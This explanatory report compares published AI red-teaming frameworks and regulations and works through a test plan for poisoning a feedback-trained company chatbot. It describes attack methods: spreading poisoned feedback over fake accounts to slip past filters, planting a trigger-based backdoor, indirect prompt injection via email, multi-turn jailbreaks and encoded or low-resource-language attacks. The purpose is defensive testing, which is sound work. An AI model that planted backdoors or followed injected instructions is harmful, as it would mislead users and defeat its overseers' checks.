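An end-to-end test for data poisoning requires someone who can break into a database, someone who can train a model on the altered data, and someone who can write the input that triggers the backdoor. Dividing the work between a red team and a validation team may still be useful, but nobody may end up testing for backdoors. The red team may leave poisoning to the validation team, which may use a test set that contains no triggers. A company can prevent this by making one person responsible for the whole test, from the first edit to the data to the model's answer.

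### A test plan for a chatbot that learns from feedback

Suppose the company from the earlier sections fine-tunes its chatbot every month on feedback from employees, who can mark an answer as helpful or type a better one. The company runs an open model on its own servers, so it has the model's weights. The testers want to know whether an employee could use the feedback form to change what the chatbot tells everyone else.

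The testers first trace how feedback gets from the form to the model. It goes into a log, a program removes duplicates and abuse, a reviewer reads a sample of the rest, and a script writes the training file. At each stage, the testers ask who can add or change an entry and whether anyone would notice.

They then prepare two sets of marked samples. The first gives a false refund period for an invented travel agency, to test whether users can teach the chatbot a false fact. The second has the chatbot answer in French whenever a question mentions an invented project, to test whether users can plant a backdoor. The testers submit half of each set from a single account and spread the other half over twenty accounts, because an attacker could use fake accounts to get around a limit on each user.

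The French samples might give the following invented results.

| Stage | One account | Twenty accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Sent through the form | 200 | 200 |
| Left after the duplicate and abuse checks | 20 | 170 |
| Left after human review | 15 | 120 |
| In the training file | 15 | 120 |

The automatic checks stop a single user who submits many samples but not a group, and the reviewer catches only some of the samples that get through. To find out whether 120 samples are enough to affect the model, the testers train several copies of it on the month's real feedback plus 0, 120, 250, 500 or 1,000 of the marked samples. They use all the real feedback because, as Clarke and colleagues found, a model trained only on the bad examples can show no sign of poisoning. They then ask each copy 200 questions that mention the invented project and 200 that do not.

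Suppose the French answers appear only in the copies with 500 or more samples. Although only 120 got through, the company could still be at risk if it keeps old feedback in the training file, because an attacker who gets 120 samples through every month will pass 500 in the fifth month. The test should therefore cover everything an attacker could get through before the company would notice, which may be a year's worth.

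The testers then run a blind test, in which a second team has a fixed time to sort copies of the model with the French backdoor from copies without it. The team can use Microsoft's scanner, compare the copies' activations with those of last month's model, or read the training file. If the scanner misses a backdoor that the testers planted, a clean scan of the real chatbot is very weak evidence that the chatbot has no backdoor.

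Before each monthly release, the company also compares the new model with the old one on a fixed set of questions. These should cover the facts that would do the most harm if the model got them wrong, such as suppliers' bank details and spending limits. OWASP advises keeping the test set separate from the training data, because an attacker who can change both can hide the damage. At this company, the people who manage the feedback should not be able to edit the questions or the expected answers.

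The company should decide beforehand what counts as a failure. A reasonable rule is that the exercise fails if any copy of the model trained on a realistic number of poisoned samples shows the planted behaviour, or if a changed answer about money reaches release without a person approving it. The company should also save each month's model and training file. If someone discovers in June that poison entered in March, the company can go back to February's model, remove everything the responsible accounts submitted and train again.

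Based on the table, the company could limit how many examples can concern the same unusual name, which would stop the twenty accounts better than a limit on each user. It could also require a second person to approve any typed correction about money. The testers should then repeat the exercise with new markers, because a filter that catches the invented project's name may not catch anything else.

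The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends watching a released system for preparatory attacks and for inputs that may contain a trigger. For this chatbot, warning signs would include a burst of feedback about one obscure name, followed by an employee asking several questions that contain that name.

### What a company can do with a rented model

A company that uses a model only through an API can still test everything it adds. If the supplier offers fine-tuning, the company can run a pipeline exercise on its own examples, even though it cannot examine the resulting weights.

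A developer can also test its document store. OWASP recommends planting false documents through the access a real attacker would have, such as a wiki edit or a comment on a ticket, and measuring whether they change the search results and the chatbot's answers. Testers should also give a document a false author or date to see whether the chatbot relies on it more. After deleting a planted document, they should check that its false statement is gone from the search index and any saved results as well as the original folder.

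The company has to rely largely on its supplier to check the model itself. It can ask where the training data came from, how the supplier screens it, and whether the supplier has tested its detectors on planted backdoors. OWASP suggests covering provenance, security practices and liability in the contract. These terms give the supplier a reason to be careful, but its answers may be incomplete, and it may not know that a page it collected two years ago was poisoned.

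A company that downloads an open model can also check the supplier's digital signature and run a scanner on the weights. A signature shows that nobody has altered the files since the supplier signed them, but it doesn't show whether anyone poisoned the training data.

Either company can run its own test questions whenever the model changes, and keep the old version until the new one passes. For important answers, it can put the same question to a different supplier's model and have a person look into any disagreement. This comparison would miss a backdoor that both models learned from the same web pages.

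The company can guard against some risks without finding the poisoned data. If the chatbot prepares payments, the application can take the account number from the accounting system instead of the model's answer. A backdoor could still make the chatbot say something false about a supplier, but it could not redirect the money.

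## How the published frameworks differ

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide is a step-by-step procedure for running a red-teaming exercise. Other documents include catalogues of attacks, records of what one red team did, and laws that require testing but don't specify a method. Developers can usually use these documents together. For example, a company with a chatbot might plan its exercise from a procedure, check a catalogue for attacks it has forgotten, and read a red team's record to learn which attacks tend to work.

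### Procedures

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work into four areas. Testers start with the model alone, including where it came from and how well its developers protected the training data. They then test what the developers put around the model, such as the system prompt, the filters and the document store. Next, they test the wider system, including its servers, software libraries and tool permissions. Finally, they study the system in use and look for people or programs that trust its output too much.

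OWASP's guide has a checklist for each area, with roughly 200 items in total. Many are only a few words long, such as "Testing cache poisoning techniques", which has no explanation of how to do it. OWASP calls the guide an introductory primer and says it lists techniques instead of complete methods.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on 20 October 2026, is more practical than the earlier guide. It has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. These phases follow an attack from beginning to end, much as a penetration test does, whereas the earlier guide's four areas are parts of a system.

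NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to OWASP's manual, described the draft that OWASP opened for comment in July. During reconnaissance, testers might work out which model a product uses from the way it refuses requests. The persistence phase covers attacks that outlast a conversation by corrupting an agent's memory or tools. This would include the false account number that a stranger's email planted in the company agent's notes, an attack that fits no category in the Japanese guide or NIST's taxonomy. After the exercise, the testers write a detection rule for each successful attack and add the attack to the automatic tests that run when developers change the system.

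The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* in May 2025. The guide covers only agents and sorts the tests into twelve categories. Testers check, for example, whether an attacker can take over an agent's permissions, whether the agent can act without alerting the person overseeing it, and whether the company can trace an action to its cause. OWASP's AI Exchange, which worked with the alliance on the guide, tells testers to use it as their main method for simulated attacks on agents.

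Ofcom describes red teaming in four steps: plan the exercise, run the attacks, analyse the results and act on them. Its discussion paper is for online services that might show people harmful content. Ofcom says the paper is not formal guidance, though it may later recommend red teaming in its codes of practice. In the paper's worked example, a social media service used mainly by children tests a new chatbot for content about eating disorders. The team includes an eating disorder specialist, creates several fictional child users with different levels of risk, and sends the chatbot 10,000 prompts.

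Ofcom also estimates how much work this would take.

| Stage | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assembling the team and agreeing the scope | 22 |
| Developing scenarios | 21 |
| Running the attacks | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 30 |
| Writing the report | 15 |
| Total | 143 |

The estimate covers a first exercise on one kind of harm and excludes computing and repairs. More than 60 percent of the time goes to work other than attacking, so a company that budgets only for the attacks will probably run out of money before analysing the results.

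### Catalogues of attacks

NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) sorts attacks by the attacker's aim and gives each attack an identifier. It lists four aims for attacks on generative AI: disrupting the service, corrupting its output, obtaining private information and getting round restrictions on misuse. One attack can serve several aims, so backdoor poisoning appears under both corrupted output and privacy. NIST wrote the taxonomy partly to provide a common vocabulary for later standards. It contains no test procedure and does not recommend how much risk to accept. NIST's page for the taxonomy still lists the March 2025 edition as current and notes an error in the index of attacks.

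NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk, suggests that organisations red-team their systems for resilience against a range of attacks, including prompt injection and data poisoning. The profile does not explain how a red team would find poisoned data, so a company could follow this advice in full by typing prompts into a finished chatbot and learn almost nothing about the chatbot's training data.

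MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point) and then by technique (how they try to achieve it). For instance, gaining access to a model is a tactic, and using its public API is one technique for it. ATLAS has separate entries for poisoning training data and for poisoning the material that a RAG system retrieves. MITRE keeps adding entries, and many of the recent ones concern agents.

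Shared names help two teams recognise that they have found the same kind of fault only if both choose the same name. Bullwinkel and colleagues label Microsoft's findings with ATLAS techniques. They list writing a request on a picture to get illegal content out of a model as prompt injection, but list persuading a model to help with a scam as jailbreaking. Both are jailbreaks in the sense used in earlier sections.

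OWASP's Top 10 is a shorter catalogue that ranks the risks of LLM applications. OWASP (2026) released a new edition on 2 September. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than its task requires, rose from sixth place to third, according to Constantin (2026) in *The hardest AI security problems...*. A company that chose its tests from the older ranking should therefore recheck what its agents are allowed to do.

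Anyone who has to satisfy several frameworks can start with OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which matches 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS and the EU AI Act. A match means only that two documents deal with the same subject, so a test that is good enough for one may not be good enough for the other.

### Microsoft's record of practice

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each finding by the system, the person the testers imitated, the techniques they used, the weakness that let them succeed, and the attack's impact. For example, a scammer might hide an instruction in an email that makes an inbox-summarising assistant show the user a malicious link. The weakness is that the model struggles to tell instructions from data, and the impact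 depends on what the link does.

Some of the most useful material covers which tests to leave out. Larger models can often read Base64, but a small model may not understand it at all, so testing the small model with encoded attacks would probably waste time. Testers cannot make this decision from a general checklist, because it depends on the model.

One operation also shows why Microsoft tests whole systems. The testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A test of the model alone would have ended with the script, without showing that running it could expose private data.

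Bullwinkel and colleagues give five case studies: the picture jailbreak, the scam, a chatbot's replies to a distressed user, gender bias in an image generator, and the outdated media library described earlier. None involves data poisoning. The most likely explanation is that the team mostly receives finished models and applications, where poisoning is hard to find. The lack of a poisoning case is weak evidence that Microsoft's products have no poisoning problem.

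One weakness of a record of practice is that the company chooses what to publish. Microsoft also has staff and tools that most developers lack. Its lessons are therefore more useful as a source of ideas than as a standard for judging someone else's exercise.

### The documents side by side

The entries below for OWASP's manual rely partly on NeuralTrust's account of the July draft.

| Document | Written for | Target | Phases | Prompt injection | Poisoning | Repeats and success | Reporting | Agents |
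|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese guide | Developers and providers | Whole LLM system | 15 steps in 3 processes | Single prompts first, then the whole system | Plants documents; leaves most training data to other checks | Experts check apparent successes | Planner's report, then manager's | As systems that act on model output |
| OWASP guide | Security staff, engineers, risk managers, executives | Model, application, infrastructure and use | 4 areas | Tests of the model, filters and stored data | Training pipeline and document store | Repeated tries and a threshold | Four levels of severity | 12 listed tasks |
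| OWASP manual | Red teams and security researchers | Models, applications and agents | 8 phases | Part of exploitation | Training data, document stores and agent memory | Success rates over one or more tries | Reproducible findings for several audiences | Throughout |
| NIST taxonomy | People who build, test or govern AI | Models, data and applications | None | Separate direct and indirect classes | Control of training data | None | None | A short section |
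| NIST profile | Organisations managing AI risk | Whole life cycle | None | Named as a target for red teaming | Named as a target for red teaming | None | Advice on documentation | No separate method |
| MITRE ATLAS | Security analysts and red teams | AI systems | Stages of an attack | Named techniques | Separate techniques for training data and retrieved data | None | Shared identifiers | Named techniques |
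| Microsoft's lessons | Other red teams | Mainly whole systems | None | Examples from operations | No case study | Many tries, to estimate frequency | Five-part description | Discussed as a growing risk |
| Ofcom's paper | Online services | Mainly the output of models and chatbots | 4 steps | A way to get harmful content | Not covered | Success rate and safety threshold | Wide publication | Not covered |
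| Cloud Security Alliance guide | People who test agents | Agents | 12 categories | Manipulation of goals and instructions | Knowledge bases and memory | Varies by test | Results for each category | Whole subject |

The documents also differ in where they tell testers to begin. The Japan AI Safety Institute and Microsoft start from the harm and work backwards to an attack. The OWASP guide goes through the parts of the system, and a catalogue starts from the attack. Starting from the harm saves time, but a team can only work backwards from harms it has thought of. A team using a checklist may remember that outsiders can write support tickets, but it may also have to go through dozens of items that do not matter for its system.

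OWASP's 2025 guide uses an unusually broad definition of an adversary, which includes the model itself and its output. Red teaming therefore also covers errors that no attacker caused. For example, one team testing a Japanese carmaker's chatbot asked about the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers. The chatbot gave Japan's limit only when asked in Japanese. When asked in English, it gave the limits of English-speaking countries. A tourist who followed that answer could break the law, but the Japanese definition of red teaming would exclude this test because nobody attacked the chatbot.

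### Which data did the attacker poison?

The word "poisoning" causes more trouble than "red teaming", because a company may test for one attack and think it has tested for another. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "data poisoning" for attacks on training data and classify attacks that use tampered documents as indirect prompt injection.

OWASP's 2025 guide starts with a similar definition of data poisoning, as manipulating training data, but its checklists also include tests for poisoning the document store, the cache of saved results and an agent's knowledge base. The July draft of the manual uses "poisoning" even more broadly. An appendix includes NeuralTrust's Echo Chamber technique, which "poisons conversational context" by getting a model to refer back to its own earlier replies until its safeguards weaken. This is a jailbreak over several turns that changes neither the training data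 nor the document store.

Suppose a supplier tells the company that its red team "tested for poisoning and found nothing". The testers may have planted a false refund policy in a document store, or they may have tried to get marked examples past the checks on the training data. The first test does not check the model for backdoors. The company should ask which data the testers altered and whether they then trained a model on it.

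The frameworks differ more in what they call "prompt injection" than in what they include in it. Microsoft calls the indirect kind a "cross-prompt injection attack", and Ofcom describes several of the same techniques as attacks on a model. Whichever term is used, the practical question is whether a person without a login can get text into the system.

### How many tries, and what counts as a fault

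OWASP's 2025 guide tells testers to repeat each prompt and set a threshold, such as flagging a prompt as a possible vulnerability if it succeeds after 15 attempts. OWASP adds that a single successful prompt injection may be enough to show a vulnerability, though testers should check whether they can reproduce it.

Fifteen tries will catch most common faults but miss most rare ones. If the tries are independent, an attack that works 20 percent of the time has about a 96 percent chance of working at least once in 15, while one that works 1 percent of the time has only a 14 percent chance.

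Ofcom recommends calculating an attack success rate and choosing a threshold above which the model counts as unsafe. Some evaluators grade replies more finely. ActiveFence, a safety company, has used a five-point scale that separates a refusal from an irrelevant reply. An irrelevant reply does no harm now, but it suggests that the model failed to recognise a dangerous request, and a more capable version might comply.

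The same test results can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether the rule is about single successful attacks or the rate of success. Suppose testers send 20 different prompts to a company's email agent, 15 times each, and one of the 300 attempts gets it to send a file to a stranger. Under OWASP's approach, the testers have found a possible vulnerability. But if the company allows up to 1 percent of attempts to succeed, the agent passes, because only 0.3 percent did.

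A rate makes sense for rude answers, because each does a little harm and the total matters. For a stolen file, a single success is the better guide. The July draft of the manual includes a useful measure for this, pass@k, which is the share of tasks in which at least one of *k* tries succeeds. If each of the 20 prompts is a separate task, the agent's pass@15 is 5 percent, much higher than the 0.3 percent rate.

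The rules for ranking a fault differ too. The Japan AI Safety Institute adds scores for feasibility and impact. OWASP's 2025 guide uses four levels, from critical faults that need immediate attention to minor ones that can wait. For agents, OWASP recommends on its AI Exchange that testers consider how far the agent can act alone and whether the effect persists into later conversations, can spread to other agents, and can be reversed. An email to a stranger can't be reversed, so it would rank high on that last factor even if the attack were difficult.

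### The company chatbot under two guides

A team that closely followed the Japanese guide would run different tests on a chatbot from a team that closely followed OWASP's 2025 guide. Both guides are voluntary, and OWASP invites readers to choose the items that suit them.

| Test | Japanese guide | OWASP's 2025 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an instruction in a document | Yes | Yes |
| Plant a false expenses policy | Yes | Yes |
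| Check whether employees can find documents they have no right to see | If the team ranks the risk high enough | Yes |
| Try to alter the help-desk answers before fine-tuning | Mainly if the chatbot keeps learning from use | Yes |
| Ask the same question in different dialects | If fairness matters for this chatbot | Yes |
| See whether employees act on wrong answers without checking | No separate step | Yes |
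| For each risk, check whether the attack gets in, the model complies and the harm gets out | Yes | No single step |
| Report serious risks that nobody tested | Yes | Not on its checklists |

In the Japanese sample exercise, the team dropped the scenario that tests document permissions because the test environment did not manage access rights. OWASP, however, lists it as a basic test for RAG systems. Its reason is that most of the attacks on Microsoft's Copilot that researchers presented at the 2024 Black Hat security conference exploited weak search permissions instead of faults in the model.

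OWASP's AI Exchange explains how to run the test without the model. Testers query the search index with the credentials of different users and compare the results with what each user may open. If the index returns a document the user may not open, the system fails the test, even if the model then doesn't use it. At the company, a tester logged in as an ordinary employee might find the misplaced salary spreadsheet within an hour, without writing any adversarial prompts.

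The Japanese team would have an advantage after finding a fault. Its planner would already have asked the personnel department whom a leak would hurt, and the team could use the three questions to tell whether the output filter had caught anything. The OWASP team might find more faults but be less sure which ones executives should care about. A sensible company would take the risk scenarios and reporting rules from the Japanese guide and check for gaps with OWASP's checklists.

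A team that used only Ofcom's paper would probably miss the spreadsheet, because it would send prompts that might produce abusive or dangerous content, not ones that might reveal a colleague's salary.

### What EU law requires

None of these documents is legally binding. Vassilev and colleagues state that NIST's practical guidance is voluntary and sets no legal standard. However, a contract can require testing. OWASP gives the example of Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, under which Microsoft defends customers against certain copyright claims. Start-ups that want this protection must red-team their systems for security, harmful content and copyright problems.

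Two articles of the EU AI Act go further. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses and change their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to make the model err. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased output feeds back into later decisions. Article 15 does not name prompt injection, although a planted instruction seems to count as an input designed to make the model err. It also does not require red-teaming.

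Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing as part of that evaluation. They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Article 55 does not mention data poisoning.

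The Act therefore names poisoning and explicitly requires adversarial testing, but in separate provisions. A provider could reasonably argue that a backdoor in a powerful model is a systemic risk and test for it under Article 55, but the wording does not require it to choose that test over running another hundred thousand prompts.

The Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed that May to postpone them.

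| Date | Duty or power |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 begins to apply to new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 applies to high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 applies to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

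Providers can sign the voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with Article 55. The code's safety and security chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists red teaming as one of several ways to evaluate a model. Its security measures include checking training data for signs of tampering, which comes closer to a rule on poisoning than anything in Article 55. However, the code treats this check as protection against insiders, which is a different problem from outsiders poisoning web pages years before a model is trained on them.

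The company's chatbot probably falls outside both articles. Answering questions about leave is not a high-risk use, though assessing employees for promotion would be. Article 55 may apply to the model's supplier, but it would not require the supplier to test the company's document store or email tool, so the company cannot assume that anyone else is legally required to find the salary spreadsheet.

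Since 11 September 2026, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers of software and connected products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Constantin contrasts this focus on vulnerabilities with OWASP's growing concern about what agents may do. An agent can do serious damage even when every component works as its manufacturer intended.

### What the United States asks for

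A US executive order of October 2023 called for guidelines on red teaming, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president, a set of voluntary commitments in which "super intelligence" means all AI.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

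The commitments add outside scrutiny, which most of the voluntary guides can only recommend. But auditors do not normally attack the system, and the deadlines Reuters reported include no test for prompt injection or data poisoning. An auditor could confirm that a company carried out its planned red teaming, even if the plan was poor. How much the accord adds will depend on whether the January standards describe a good test.

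### Detailed rules or flexible guidance

People who want detailed rules can point to how hard it is to judge a red team from outside. In 2024, Ofcom found no industry standards for red teaming. Evaluators did not know what to aim for, and outsiders could not tell which exercises were robust. Results were hard to compare even within one organisation, because every exercise used different prompts. Experts also told Ofcom that some companies were so eager to release a product that they skipped fixing the flaws they found. A binding rule to retest before release would make it harder to skip those fixes.

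The EU wrote its AI Act on the assumption that such rules would exist. Article 55 requires "standardised protocols", and under the Act a developer that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty. Advice that is now voluntary may therefore become a test of compliance. OWASP's *AI Exchange* says it shaped both ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the AI Act.

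The case against detailed rules is that attacks change faster than standards. Some developers told Ofcom they feared a prescriptive standard would "lock in" one approach while the field was still young. CAISI's tests of old and new attacks on the same agent show how much a fixed list of attacks can miss. A company that had passed the tests on an official list would also have less reason to look for anything else.

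Flexibility also helps small developers. Ofcom points out that a single person can test a handful of harms, but that person could not meet a rule written for a company with 17 testers. Bullwinkel and colleagues want red teams to describe their methods and findings in a common way, but think individual frameworks are often too restrictive. They invite others to use only the parts of Microsoft's framework that suit their own work.

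Both sides have a good case because they are mostly talking about different rules. A standard that prescribes what testers must report about their attempts can last much longer than one that prescribes attacks, which will soon be out of date. OWASP already recommends on its AI Exchange that testers report every category of threat they did not test, and it treats these gaps as findings. That rule would have been useful ten years ago, and following it costs a small company almost nothing.

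Detailed rules are also easier to write for poisoning than for prompt injection. Nobody can list next year's injections, but a regulator could require a developer to record where its training data came from, store hashes of it, and try once a year to get marked samples past its own checks, none of which requires knowing the attacker's trigger.

In the meantime, companies that buy red teaming can set their own rules. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project includes criteria for assessing firms that sell these tests. The company with the chatbot could put the most important criteria in its contract, along with a requirement that the firm test the document store as well as the chat window.
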